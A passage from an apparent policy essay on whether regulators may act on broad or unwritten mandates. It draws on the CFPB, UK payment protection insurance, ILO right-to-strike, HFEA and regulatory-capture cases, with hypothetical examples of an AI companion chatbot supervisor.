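The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking associations sued in Texas. Mondaq's *CFPB Seeks Dismissal of Pending UDAAP Examination Manual Litigation* reports that they argued the CFPB had no authority over this kind of discrimination and should have consulted the public because the change was really a new rule. On 8 September 2023 Judge J. Campbell Barker ruled for them and set the change aside.

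Barker held that whether the CFPB could police discrimination throughout the financial industry was a major question, and that Congress had not clearly granted it that power. The CFPB's statute treats unfairness and discrimination as separate subjects. When Congress does forbid discrimination, it usually names the groups it protects and the defences a company may use. Barker also accepted an argument that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional, which the Supreme Court rejected in a different case the following year.

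The CFPB's reading fitted the words of its statute better than the NAACP's had fitted the power and gas acts. A bank that turns a customer away because of race plainly injures that customer, and it is hard to think of a benefit that outweighs the injury. But the manual also covered inadvertent discrimination, and the word "unfair" does not specify which groups are protected. A bank that closed its rural branches would affect older customers more than younger ones, and could not tell from the statute whether this was illegal.

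No higher court decided who was right. The CFPB appealed, but after the change of administration in 2025 it dropped the appeal and made a deal with the banks to eliminate the change to the manual, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Drops Appeal Over Biden-Era Policy on 'Unfair' Practices* (2025). Orrick's *CFPB dismisses and withdraws from several cases* (2025) reports that the appeals court dismissed the case with prejudice on 30 April 2025, so the CFPB cannot bring the appeal again. The best-known American ruling on whether discrimination can be an unfair practice is therefore the decision of a single trial judge.

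### Payment protection insurance in Britain

British judges sided with the regulator on a similar question in 2011. Banks had sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower falls ill or loses a job. Many buyers could never have claimed on it, some because they were self-employed and had no employer to dismiss them, and others because they did not know they had bought it.

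The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, had detailed rules on how to sell insurance. It also had eleven general principles, one of which required firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. In August 2010 the FSA told firms to use the principles as well as the detailed rules when they assessed complaints about past sales. If the complaints revealed a recurring fault, firms also had to consider customers who had not complained.

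The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike this down. It argued that the detailed rules stated what a seller had to do, so the FSA could not use the principles to add further duties. The FSA's own handbook also prevented customers from suing over a breach of the principles, so the association argued that a breach could not entitle anybody to compensation.

Mr Justice Ouseley rejected both arguments in April 2011. He described the principles as the "ever present substrata" to which the FSA had added specific rules. A firm always had to obey the principles, even if it had followed the specific rules. Customers could not sue a firm for breaching the principles, but the regulator and the Financial Ombudsman Service could still require redress.

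The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Parliament told it to decide each case by what the ombudsman considers "fair and reasonable", and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that the ombudsman must take the law into account but may depart from it if he explains why. He therefore has a wide standard to apply and, unlike most public-sector ombudsmen, can make binding decisions.

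The banks decided not to appeal, and by the end of 2019 firms had paid more than £38 billion in refunds and compensation. An American court would be unlikely to let an agency do something this expensive on the basis of the word "fairly". But the FSA had a much stronger legal position than the CFPB. Parliament had given it the power to make general rules, and it had published the principles under that power years before most of the disputed sales. Regulating the sale of financial products was also its ordinary work.

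The judgment still gave firms reason to complain, because a bank that had followed every detailed instruction could learn years later that it had treated its customers unfairly. The Supreme Court took the duty of fairness further beyond the written rules in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance* (2014). Mrs Plevin had not known that almost 72% of her insurance premium went on commission. No rule required the lender to tell her, but the Court held that its silence made the relationship unfair under a general clause in consumer credit law.

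Financial firms have long complained that the ombudsman acts as a second regulator. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to change the "fair and reasonable" test. The ombudsman would have to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had complied with the relevant rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, the FSA's successor, as the regulator intended. If a rule's meaning was unclear, the ombudsman would have to ask the regulator. The new test required an Act of Parliament.

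Such a reform would not return Britain to the banks' 2011 position, because the regulator's rules still include general principles and, since July 2023, have also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An ombudsman could still find that a bank had obeyed every detailed rule but broken a general one, though the regulator would have the final say on what the general rule meant. Decisions would be more predictable, but customers would lose an independent opinion when the regulator had misjudged what was fair.

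### The right to strike at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly adopt labour treaties. Its Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects freedom of association, and 158 countries have ratified it (Novitz and Hendy, 2026, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*). The convention gives unions the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but does not mention strikes.

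The ILO supervises its member states through several committees. The Committee of Experts, which now has 20 independent members, examines governments' reports on how they apply the treaties. The Committee on Freedom of Association, whose members are drawn equally from governments, employers and unions, deals with complaints. Neither committee can issue a binding order.

In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association described the right to strike as an essential part of trade union rights. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) explains that this case concerned Jamaica, then a British colony, and a different convention. The committee did not connect strikes with Convention No. 87. The Committee of Experts did so in 1959, but wrote only of a "possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. It took a firmer view in 1973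 and 1983, and in 1992 it wrote explicitly that the right to organise activities includes strikes.

The employers had begun to object in 1989. They argued that the convention did not contain the right to strike and that the experts had no authority to interpret it, since the ILO's constitution gives that task to the International Court of Justice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), they also argued that member states had never formally approved the experts' interpretation and that the experts were undermining legal certainty.

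Each year a conference committee of governments, employers and unions selects some of the most serious cases for discussion. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss any case that involved a right to strike. Employers and unions could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no cases that year. It later resumed its work, but it has kept strikes out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87 ever since.

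After years of failed negotiations, the ILO's Governing Body asked the World Court for an opinion in November 2023. The workers' group had wanted to ask whether the convention protects the right to strike, and whether the Committee of Experts had the authority to say so and to define the limits of the right. The Governing Body removed the question about authority before it voted.

On 21 May 2026 the World Court concluded by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges started with the text. A strike is something unions do to defend their members, so it can be an "activity" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the convention does not exclude it. They then considered the convention's purpose of guaranteeing freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. They also relied on two UN human rights treaties that nearly all of the convention's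 member countries have joined, one of which expressly protects the right to strike.

The judges did not accept every argument for the right to strike. A significant majority of the member countries agreed with the committees, but some had openly disagreed, so the judges would not treat the committees' interpretation as adopted by all the parties. The drafting records from 1947 and 1948 did not settle the matter. They were mostly about strikes by public officials, though a few governments had wanted to leave strikes out of the convention altogether.

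Judge Peter Tomka, who dissented, thought those records left little doubt that the drafters had not meant to include the right to strike. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" (UN Geneva, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN world court*, 2026). Pradhan agrees with the result but thinks the judges should have done more to base it on what states had consented to (*The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, 2026). Novitz and Hendy, who support the unions, are surprised only that the vote was not unanimous.

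The judges' comments on the committees themselves matter more for other supervisors. They held that a court may give "great weight" to the committees' interpretation, because the committees monitor how states apply the convention, but that a court is not obliged to follow it. They declined to decide whether the Committee of Experts had the authority to interpret the convention, because the Governing Body had deliberately dropped that question.

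Vogt, in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, nevertheless concludes that the court affirmed the experts' competence and comprehensively rejected the employers' claim that they had exceeded their mandate. Vogt, who works for a workers' rights organisation, reads too much into the opinion. A court can find an adviser's reading of a contract convincing without deciding that the adviser had any power to impose it. But Tomka read the opinion in much the same way as Vogt, and feared the result. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026) reports his view that the majority, by giving the committees great weight, had implicitly answered the question it had not been asked. Judge Dalveer Bhandari would have given them only "due weight", depending on the expertise and agreement behind each statement.

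The opinion also left open what the right to strike includes, such as how much notice a union must give and whether hospital staff may walk out. The committees will presumably keep answering such questions, and the employers can keep disputing their authority to do so. The committees' long campaign has also had little effect on many governments. Wolters Kluwer cites a trade union survey which found that 131 countries, 87% of those it covered, restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025.

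### When a broad reading succeeds

| Case | Legal ground | Binding power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC employment rules, from 1969 | Equal protection; "public interest" | Yes, through licences | Supreme Court approved a statutory basis in a 1976 footnote; appeals court struck down later versions in 1998 and 2001 |
| *NAACP v. FPC*, 1976 | "Public interest"; "just and reasonable" prices | Yes, over prices | No general power over discrimination, but a duty to keep its costs out of prices |
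| Ban on evictions, 2021 | Purpose of a public health law | Yes | Supreme Court ended it |
| OSHA vaccination rule, 2022 | Purpose of a workplace safety law | Yes | Supreme Court blocked it |
| CFPB examination manual, 2022 | General clause on unfair practices | Indirect, through inspections | Trial judge set it aside; CFPB dropped its appeal |
| British payment protection insurance, 2011 | General principles in the regulator's rules; "fair and reasonable" test | Yes | High Court upheld it; firms paid over £38 billion |
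| ILO right to strike, 2026 | Broad wording and purpose of a treaty | No | World Court agreed by ten votes to four; committees' authority undecided |

Binding power does not explain which bodies succeeded, because the British regulator and the ILO's committees both won and only the regulator had it. The type of legal ground does not explain it either, because the CFPB and the British regulator both relied on a general duty of fairness but had different outcomes.

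A better explanation is how far the body moved from its usual subject. The FSA was deciding how firms should sell financial products, and the ILO's committees were deciding what unions may do under a treaty about unions. The FPC would have had to supervise hiring, which Congress had given to another agency. The public health agency had moved into housing, and the CFPB into a field where Congress had passed separate laws. Courts seem more willing to let a body apply a new value to its own subject than a familiar value to someone else's. If so, a consumer authority that objects to how a companion app keeps customers from leaving has a better chance in court than one that tries to reduce loneliness.

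Seven cases cannot establish this. They are well known because somebody fought them, while broad readings that everyone accepted get little attention. The clear defeats are all American and the clear victories are not, so the difference may lie in the courts rather than in what the supervisors did. OSHA's victory over SeaWorld supports the claim a little, because it was an American case in which a safety agency applied a general clause to safety at work. But the As-Siddieq case is evidence against it. The Dutch education inspectorate was judging what a school taught, which is central to its usual work, and the ministry still lost because the citizenship duty was too vague.

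## Legitimacy: who has the right to choose the values

Even if a court rules that the law lets a supervisor act on an unwritten value, people may still object that an unelected body should not choose values for everyone else. This is an objection to the body's legitimacy, a word with two meanings.

Lawyers and philosophers usually use "legitimacy" to mean a body's right to make decisions that others must obey. Social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, usually mean people's belief that the body has that right. Suppose a consumer authority that may only issue fines orders a companion chatbot off the market, and 80% of the public applauds. The public believes the authority had the right to do this, but it didn't. A tax office that correctly collects a hated tax does have the right, though the public may not believe so. If people stop believing that a regulator has the right to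 act, it may soon lose its powers, as the FTC nearly did after it tried to restrict children's advertising.

### What a regulator can claim for itself

Baldwin, Cave and Lodge's textbook *Understanding Regulation* lists five claims that a regulator can make when people challenge its authority. A health regulator that wanted companion chatbots to stop pleading with lonely adults might make them like this:

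- **Legislative authority:** Parliament gave us the job of protecting users.
- **Accountability:** A court can overrule us, and a parliamentary committee can question us.
- **Fair procedure:** We heard the companies and their users before we decided.
- **Expertise:** Our staff understand how these products affect people.
- **Results:** Fewer people will come to harm, at a reasonable cost.

Legislative authority is normally the best of these sources of legitimacy, but it is weakest in a gap, where the legislature has said nothing specific. Expertise is of limited help. A psychologist can estimate how many users of an absorbing AI companion stop seeing their friends, but research cannot settle whether an adult's freedom to keep using it matters more than his isolation. Justifying a decision by its results requires the same kind of judgement, because someone has to decide which results count.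 A regulator acting in a gap therefore has to rely more on accountability and fair procedure.

Windholz and Hodge, in *Conceptualising Social and Economic Regulation* (2012), argue that all regulation mixes economic and social values, and that the secondary values help make it acceptable. An oversight body would therefore not become more legitimate just by ignoring every value except its main one. A workplace safety regulator that ignored cost would soon lose employers' cooperation, and an electricity regulator that let pensioners freeze for the sake of efficiency would lose the cooperation of nearly everyone.

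### The democratic objection

The main argument against letting a regulator choose values has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices between contested values belong to an elected legislature.
2. A regulator that acts in a gap makes such a choice.
3. It therefore has no right to act.

Voters can remove legislators, and people who lose a vote can try to win the next one, but voters have no similar way to remove a regulator's staff.

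Defenders of regulators reply that legislatures often choose broad words on purpose. Congress did so in 1914, when it gave up trying to list unfair business practices. An official who applies the word "unfair" to a new practice is carrying out the legislature's choice, including its choice not to decide everything itself. This is a good reply, but only for a body whose mandate contains such broad wording.

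Broad wording can also mean that the legislature never made a deliberate choice about values. Short, in *In Search of the Public Interest* (2023), quotes the American judge J. Skelly Wright, who thought that a divided Congress found it easier to put vague language about the public interest into a statute and leave the agency to get the job done.

Writing more into the statute may not help. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, must protect present and future consumers, including their interests in lower greenhouse gas emissions and a secure supply. It must also have regard to people who are disabled, elderly or poor, or who live in the countryside. *How statutory duties shape the decision making of an economic regulator* (Harker and Reader, 2022) describes how governments kept adding objectives like these, which often conflict. A tariff rule might take £90 a year off the bills of three million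 poor households and add £10 to the bills of 27 million others. The statute mentions both groups but has no rule for deciding whether the saving for one justifies the increase for the other. British courts rarely settle such questions, because they leave a regulator's reading of its duties alone unless it is irrational.

If regulators don't choose the values, the president may do so instead of the legislature. Barksdale, in *The Presidency and Administrative Value Selection* (1993), examines orders in which President Reagan told American agencies to weigh costs against benefits and, later, to consider their rules' effects on the family and on the states. She accepts that agencies often have to choose values because their statutes are silent or contradictory. But she objects to a president making the choice alone, because presidential decisions usually exclude political outsiders, whereas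 an agency can hold an open procedure. The FTC reopened its order against Rytr under a White House plan, so a president could still take over such choices today. Anyone who wants to take them away from regulators has to explain how the legislature will get them.

Acting in a gap also does not always mean choosing between contested values. When the FTC acted against the maker of tractors that sprayed hot fuel at their drivers, the company could dispute the risk and the cost of a warning, but not that burns are bad. The democratic objection is much stronger in the case of the lonely man and his chatbot, because many people think an adult should be free to spend his evenings as he likes, even if it makes him lonelier.

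Defenders of intervention also point out that doing nothing harms people. If every supervisor waits for a statute, the company keeps collecting the man's subscription while he loses touch with his friends. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any power, since an official can nearly always find someone who is harmed. The American public health agency could point to many when it banned evictions. Because inaction can do harm, a supervisor owes the public an explanation when it leaves a gap alone, and it should tell the legislature about the gap. But that harm is a much weaker reason for issuing a binding order.

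A last reply is that a fair procedure can make up for the missing vote. Barksdale wants agencies to choose values through broad participation and deliberation, to build agreement before they act. This would be better than deciding behind closed doors, but people can take part without consenting to the outcome. A user who asks a hearing to leave his chatbot companion alone, and loses, has not agreed to the decision and did not elect the people who spoke on the other side.

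The objection is therefore strongest when a body with no general clause issues a binding order on a disputed value, in a country whose legislature could have acted. It is weak against a report, because a report leaves the choice to the legislature.

### How American agencies used "public interest"

The objection would matter more if regulators with broad mandates regularly used them to impose their own values. Short tested whether they do. The phrase "public interest" appears at least 1,280 times in the US federal code, mostly in provisions that give agencies power, and critics have long said that it can mean whatever an agency wants. She selected 276 decisions by three federal agencies and one Californian agency in which "public interest" was the deciding test and the parties argued about what it required. For each decision, she recorded how the agency defined the phrase, whether it claimed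 wide freedom to interpret it, and which arguments it accepted.

| Agency | What it decided | Decisions in the sample | Decisions claiming broad discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission and its successor | Railway mergers | 35 (1923–1999) | 3 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Communications mergers | 60 (1943–2019) | 10 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and its predecessor | Electricity company mergers | 94 (1937–2020) | 0 |
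| California's water board | Rights to use water | 87 (1927–2015) | 6 |

The agencies took their definitions from their statutes and kept them fairly stable for decades. When a definition changed, it was usually because of a new law or a court ruling. In 1989 the energy commission refused to consider how a merger would affect the companies' employees and shareholders, because it did not think its duty to the public interest extended to them.

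Economic arguments dominated the federal decisions. Short counted 347 justifications in the railway cases, of which 199 concerned efficiency and only 14 appealed to values outside the statutes. Towns warned the railway commission that a merger would make them lose jobs, tax revenue and standing, and it rejected all but one of these objections. The communications commission accepted four of 24 objections based on harm to communities.

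The railway commission also had an office whose lawyers travelled around the country, held hearings and helped people prepare testimony. This is close to what Barksdale recommends. But the commission rejected most of the office's arguments in Short's sample, and Congress stopped funding the office after a few years.

California's water board cited environmental and community values far more often, mainly because the state legislature had written them into the water code. Even there, the board rarely based a refusal on these values alone. It usually combined them with older legal doctrines, such as whether any unclaimed water was left.

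The results suggest that a vague mandate is unlikely to make a regulator overreach, but also unlikely to make it bold. Short suggests that some agencies may even have done less than Congress wanted, by giving little weight to values that their statutes told them to consider. If so, restraint can also be undemocratic. A legislature that wants an AI supervisor to weigh loneliness or dignity would be unwise to rely on the phrase "public interest".

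Still, Short studied case-by-case decisions about mergers and water rights, with lawyers on both sides. She left out general rules because agencies seldom explain in them what "the public interest" means. She also left out broadcast licences, because the constitutional right to free speech limits what the FCC can do with them. Her sample therefore excludes the FCC's rules against discrimination in hiring, one of the boldest uses of the phrase. The decisions she studied were written, and an agency that expects a court to read its reasons will naturally cite the statute. She thinks fear of conservative federal judges does not fully explain the agencies' restraint, because the Californian board showed similar restraint in a more liberal state.

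### What the public believes

Surveys show many people want AI regulated, including people who doubt their government can do it. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and the share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Americans were almost evenly divided. In another 2025 Pew report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

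*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 British respondents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

This evidence does not show that an AI supervisor has the right to act on a contested value. The Pew questions were about countries and governments, and most people have never dealt with an AI supervisor. People who agree that someone should be able to withdraw a dangerous product may still disagree about whether a clingy chatbot is dangerous.

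A supervisor might win acceptance for an unwelcome decision by making it fairly, as the psychologist Tom Tyler thought authorities could. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts. He found that those who felt fairly treated saw the authorities as more legitimate, even when they had not got what they wanted. But interviews like these cannot fully separate cause from effect, because someone who is angry about a decision may remember the procedure as unfair.

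*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Lindholm, 2019) reports experiments that varied the procedure and the outcome separately. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but liking the outcome mattered far more. Feinstein's *Legitimizing Agencies* (2024) tested what makes Americans see an agency's decision as legitimate. Involving expert civil servants helped, public participation helped less, and presidential control did not help.

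The better reasons for holding a hearing are that the supervisor may learn something and that a court will have a record to review. A hearing probably won't make a company much happier about having to remove a profitable feature.

### Britain's fertility regulator

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed British fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. The science it regulates moves fast, and people hold irreconcilable views about the embryo, so the HFEA is one of the best test cases for how a regulator can make value choices and survive.

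The statute of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grew out of a 1984 report by a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. According to Gresham College's *Ethics, embryos and infertility*, the committee believed that people wanted "some principles or other" to govern the new techniques, and the resulting Act of 1990 embodied a common moral position. Parliament settled some of the hardest questions itself. For example, it banned keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. It left much of the rest to the HFEA and barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it.

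#### Cloned embryos

The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". A few years later, scientists learned to make animal embryos without fertilisation, by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an ordinary body cell. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that a human embryo made this way would fall outside the definition and therefore outside the HFEA's control. He opposed cloning, but winning the case would force Parliament to deal with it.

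In November 2001 a High Court judge agreed with Bruno Quintavalle in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. Parliament hurriedly made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal then reversed the judgment, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, at the time the highest court, upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*.

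Lord Steyn said that courts should generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning they apply it to present conditions. Lord Bingham gave the example of an old law about dogs, which could never cover cats but could cover an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog. Parliament had wanted to control the use of live human embryos outside the body, and a cloned embryo was one of those.

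The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that promotes public debate about fertility and genetics, published a commentary describing the relief among legislators and scientists. If the judges had decided otherwise, research on cloned embryos would have been effectively unregulated. The charity also published an opponent's reply, *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, which argued that Parliament had known about cloning in 1990 and had meant to ban it, since the Act made one form of it a crime. The judges read that ban as covering only the replacement of a nucleus in an existing embryo. The opponent had a fair point about the mood of Parliament in 1990, but a statute written to protect embryos would have worked strangely if it had left cloned ones unprotected.

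#### Tissue typing

The next case was harder, because the HFEA had made a moral choice of its own. Raj and Shahana Hashmi had a son, Zain, with a serious inherited blood disorder. They wanted to use IVF to have a healthy child whose tissue matched his, so that cells from the baby's umbilical cord could treat him. In December 2001 the HFEA announced that it would allow this under certain conditions, and issued a licence two months later.

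One condition was that the embryo had to be at risk of the disease, so that the test might also benefit the future child. The Hashmis met this condition, but in 2002 the HFEA turned down the Whitaker family, whose son Charlie had a blood disorder that a new baby was unlikely to inherit. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago instead. In 2004 the HFEA dropped the condition. It had made a moral distinction between two families with seriously ill sons and then abandoned it, without a vote in Parliament on either decision.

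Josephine Quintavalle's campaign group, Comment on Reproductive Ethics, challenged the policy in court. The Act let the HFEA license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to be placed in a woman, but did not define "suitable". *Reproductive Opportunities and Regulatory Challenges* notes that the challenge was far from hopeless, because the Act made no specific provision for testing embryos. The High Court upheld the challenge in December 2002. In *Regina (Quintaville) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, the judge held that a tissue match did nothing to help a woman carry a child.

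The Court of Appeal disagreed, and so did all five judges in the House of Lords, in *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2005). Lord Hoffmann wrote that the meaning of "suitable" depends on context, using the example of a hat that suits the races at Royal Ascot but not a cattle market. A mother could reasonably think an embryo unsuitable because it could not help her sick son. BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* reports that the ruling let the HFEA license genetic diagnosis and tissue typing, together or separately. Another judge, Lord Brown, thought the HFEA was unlikely ever to propose licensing selection for purely social reasons, and expected Parliament to stop it at once if it did.

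The ruling drew a great deal of freedom from one adjective. The article *Quintavalle* argues that the judges misread a strict statute and ignored what would happen to healthy embryos that did not match. The ruling did not claim to answer the moral question. The Progress Educational Trust's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* says that people may disagree about who is best suited to make such decisions, but that the judges had made clear who had the legal right to make them.

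Some MPs had worried about the HFEA's freedom even before the ruling. In its *Fifth Report*, from March 2005, the Select Committee on Science and Technology noted how often the meaning of the Act had ended up in court, and said it wanted Parliament to have more say in ethical policy and the HFEA less. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act to explicitly allow tissue typing, within limits, and to prohibit choosing a child's sex for social reasons. The amendments left the HFEA's decision in place but greatly reduced the freedom that the judges had found in the word "suitable".

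#### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can keep a mother from passing on these faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. But the resulting child has DNA from three people, and a daughter may pass the donor's DNA on to her own children.

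The HFEA could not allow this by interpreting a word more broadly. The 2008 amendments prohibited clinics from using eggs or embryos with altered DNA, but let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease if both Houses of Parliament approved. The HFEA's role was to advise. From 2011 it convened expert panels on safety, and in 2012 it ran a public consultation with workshops, open meetings, a representative survey and a questionnaire open to anyone. In March 2013 it told the government that there was broad public support.

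Critics pointed out that most respondents to the open questionnaire opposed the technique. When the government consulted on draft regulations in 2014, opponents again outnumbered supporters, by roughly 1,150 to 700. The HFEA had reason to give more weight to the survey and the workshops, because an open questionnaire mostly attracts people who already feel strongly. But a regulator that runs several kinds of consultation and then decides which one represents the public still has a lot of power over what counts as public opinion.

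Parliament made the decision in February 2015. The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 on a free vote, in which parties did not tell their members how to vote. The House of Lords approved them by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and must approve each patient's treatment. In July 2025 doctors reported the births of eight children.

The law gave the HFEA its power to act on cloned embryos and tissue typing, and protected it when opponents sued, but there is little sign that the court rulings changed opponents' minds. The consultation on mitochondrial donation helped ministers argue that the public was not hostile, and it made objections public before Parliament voted. Nobody measured whether the consultation made opponents more willing to accept the result, and the experiments on fair procedure suggest that any effect was small. The vote answered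 the democratic objection, because opponents who still thought the decision wrong could no longer say that an unelected body had made it.

An AI supervisor would find it hard to wait for Parliament as the HFEA did. The regulations took effect in October 2015, more than two and a half years after the HFEA gave its advice. The delay was hard on waiting families, but no British clinic could lawfully offer the treatment in the meantime. A company can usually sell a companion chatbot until somebody forbids it, so the product would stay on the market while the supervisor waited.

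## Regulatory capture and the freedom to use judgement

A supervisor that can act without waiting for Parliament can also decide to leave a company alone, and that decision may be worth a lot of money to the company. Critics therefore expect wide mandates to encourage regulatory capture. They may be right, but people allege capture far more often than they prove it, and there is little direct evidence on whether discretion makes it more common.

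### How an industry captures its regulator

The simplest form of capture is an exchange of favours. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit and pays political parties for it with votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Each firm gains a lot, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

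A regulator that takes no favours may still depend on the industry for information, and its officials may lack the time or skill to check what companies tell them. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". Companies send an agency masses of complex material, knowing that the law requires it to consider everything it receives.

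Kwak focuses on a shared outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have high status or move in the same social circles. Experiments support part of this, since participants trust members of their own group more even when the experimenter formed the groups arbitrarily. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up the new consumer finance bureau. A company executive introduced himself to an employee of the agency that regulated banks, thinking this person was one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

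### What it takes to prove capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' view of things. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

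Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture too easily, often because a firm had a motive or benefited from a decision. Their own definition requires that regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute.
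2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry sought this change and did enough to have plausibly caused a significant part of it.

If a consumer authority lets a companion chatbot keep pleading with lonely users and the company's revenue rises, that alone would not prove capture, because the authority may have judged honestly that adults can look after themselves. The evidence would be much stronger if the authority had planned to act but dropped the case after the company offered the authority's director a job.

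Officials can also give way to companies to protect their reputations. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that public-spirited officials may make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of the news. She tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, and found that where commissioners served longer terms, commissions reviewed prices more often and households paid less. If companies slowly won commissioners over, longer terms should have made the commissions more lenient.

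The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. It is especially hard to meet for cultural capture because, as Kwak admits, one can seldom prove why an official came to believe something. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without any regulation. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, which is the more relevant danger for an AI supervisor that fails to act when there is a gap in its mandate.

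### Does discretion make capture easier?

In 1975 Donald Baker, a senior official at the US Justice Department, told a Senate hearing that the trouble with the Civil Aeronautics Board was its discretion. Regulatory agencies had generally received broad discretion, he said, and had generally used it in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate.

If a rule forbids a chatbot to send messages after a user has said goodbye, anyone with a phone can check whether the company complies and whether the authority reacts. But if the law forbids only "unfair" messages, the authority can close the case by citing the autonomy of adults, and an outsider cannot tell whether it was exercising judgement or doing the company a favour. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Capture in Enforcement* makes a similar point about officials who can choose among many possible targets, and recommends limiting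 their freedom.

The regulated company also has the strongest reason to seek the favour. If the pleading messages earn it $20 million a year from two million users, it can afford several lawyers and a former official to argue its case. Each user loses only $10 a year, which is too little to be worth writing a letter about.

The same imbalance exists, however, when legislators write specific rules, as Stigler's own examples show. In the early 1930s, railways wanted protection from trucks, and American states set weight limits for trucks. Texas and Louisiana had a precise rule that allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Carpenter and Moss note that Stigler's classic cases were mostly laws passed by state legislatures, not decisions by agencies with discretion.

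A company can get the same result more quietly by helping to draft a specific rule. It might persuade a legislature to ban emotional messages in the first five minutes after a user says goodbye, knowing that its own chatbot's messages work best after ten. Even an honest authority could then do nothing about them. Under a general clause, the company would have to persuade the authority again whenever a new director took over or a journalist found a new victim.

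Even without regulatory capture, a rule can go out of date. Montagnes and Wolton argue in *Rule versus Discretion* that fixed rules encourage firms to invest by reducing uncertainty, but do not adapt to circumstances. The Dutch health inspectorate met this problem when care companies used financial arrangements to get round a ban on profits. An authority bound by such a rule serves the companies' interests even though they have not captured it.

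### What the studies show

There is little evidence to show which argument is right. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call weak evidence an open secret across research on capture. The most relevant comparisons of rules with discretion come from public purchasing and pollution inspections, and they do not test what happens when a regulator applies a general clause.

A Hungarian reform gave public buyers more freedom to choose a contractor for contracts below a certain value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that buyers manipulated contract values to get below the threshold. They paid higher prices to less productive contractors, and firms with political connections benefited.

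An experiment in India, however, supports letting regulators use their judgement. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on work with an environmental regulator that normally chose which factories to inspect. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers doubled the number of inspections for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's discretion was limited to choosing which factories to inspect, though, and did not extend to deciding what counted as pollution.

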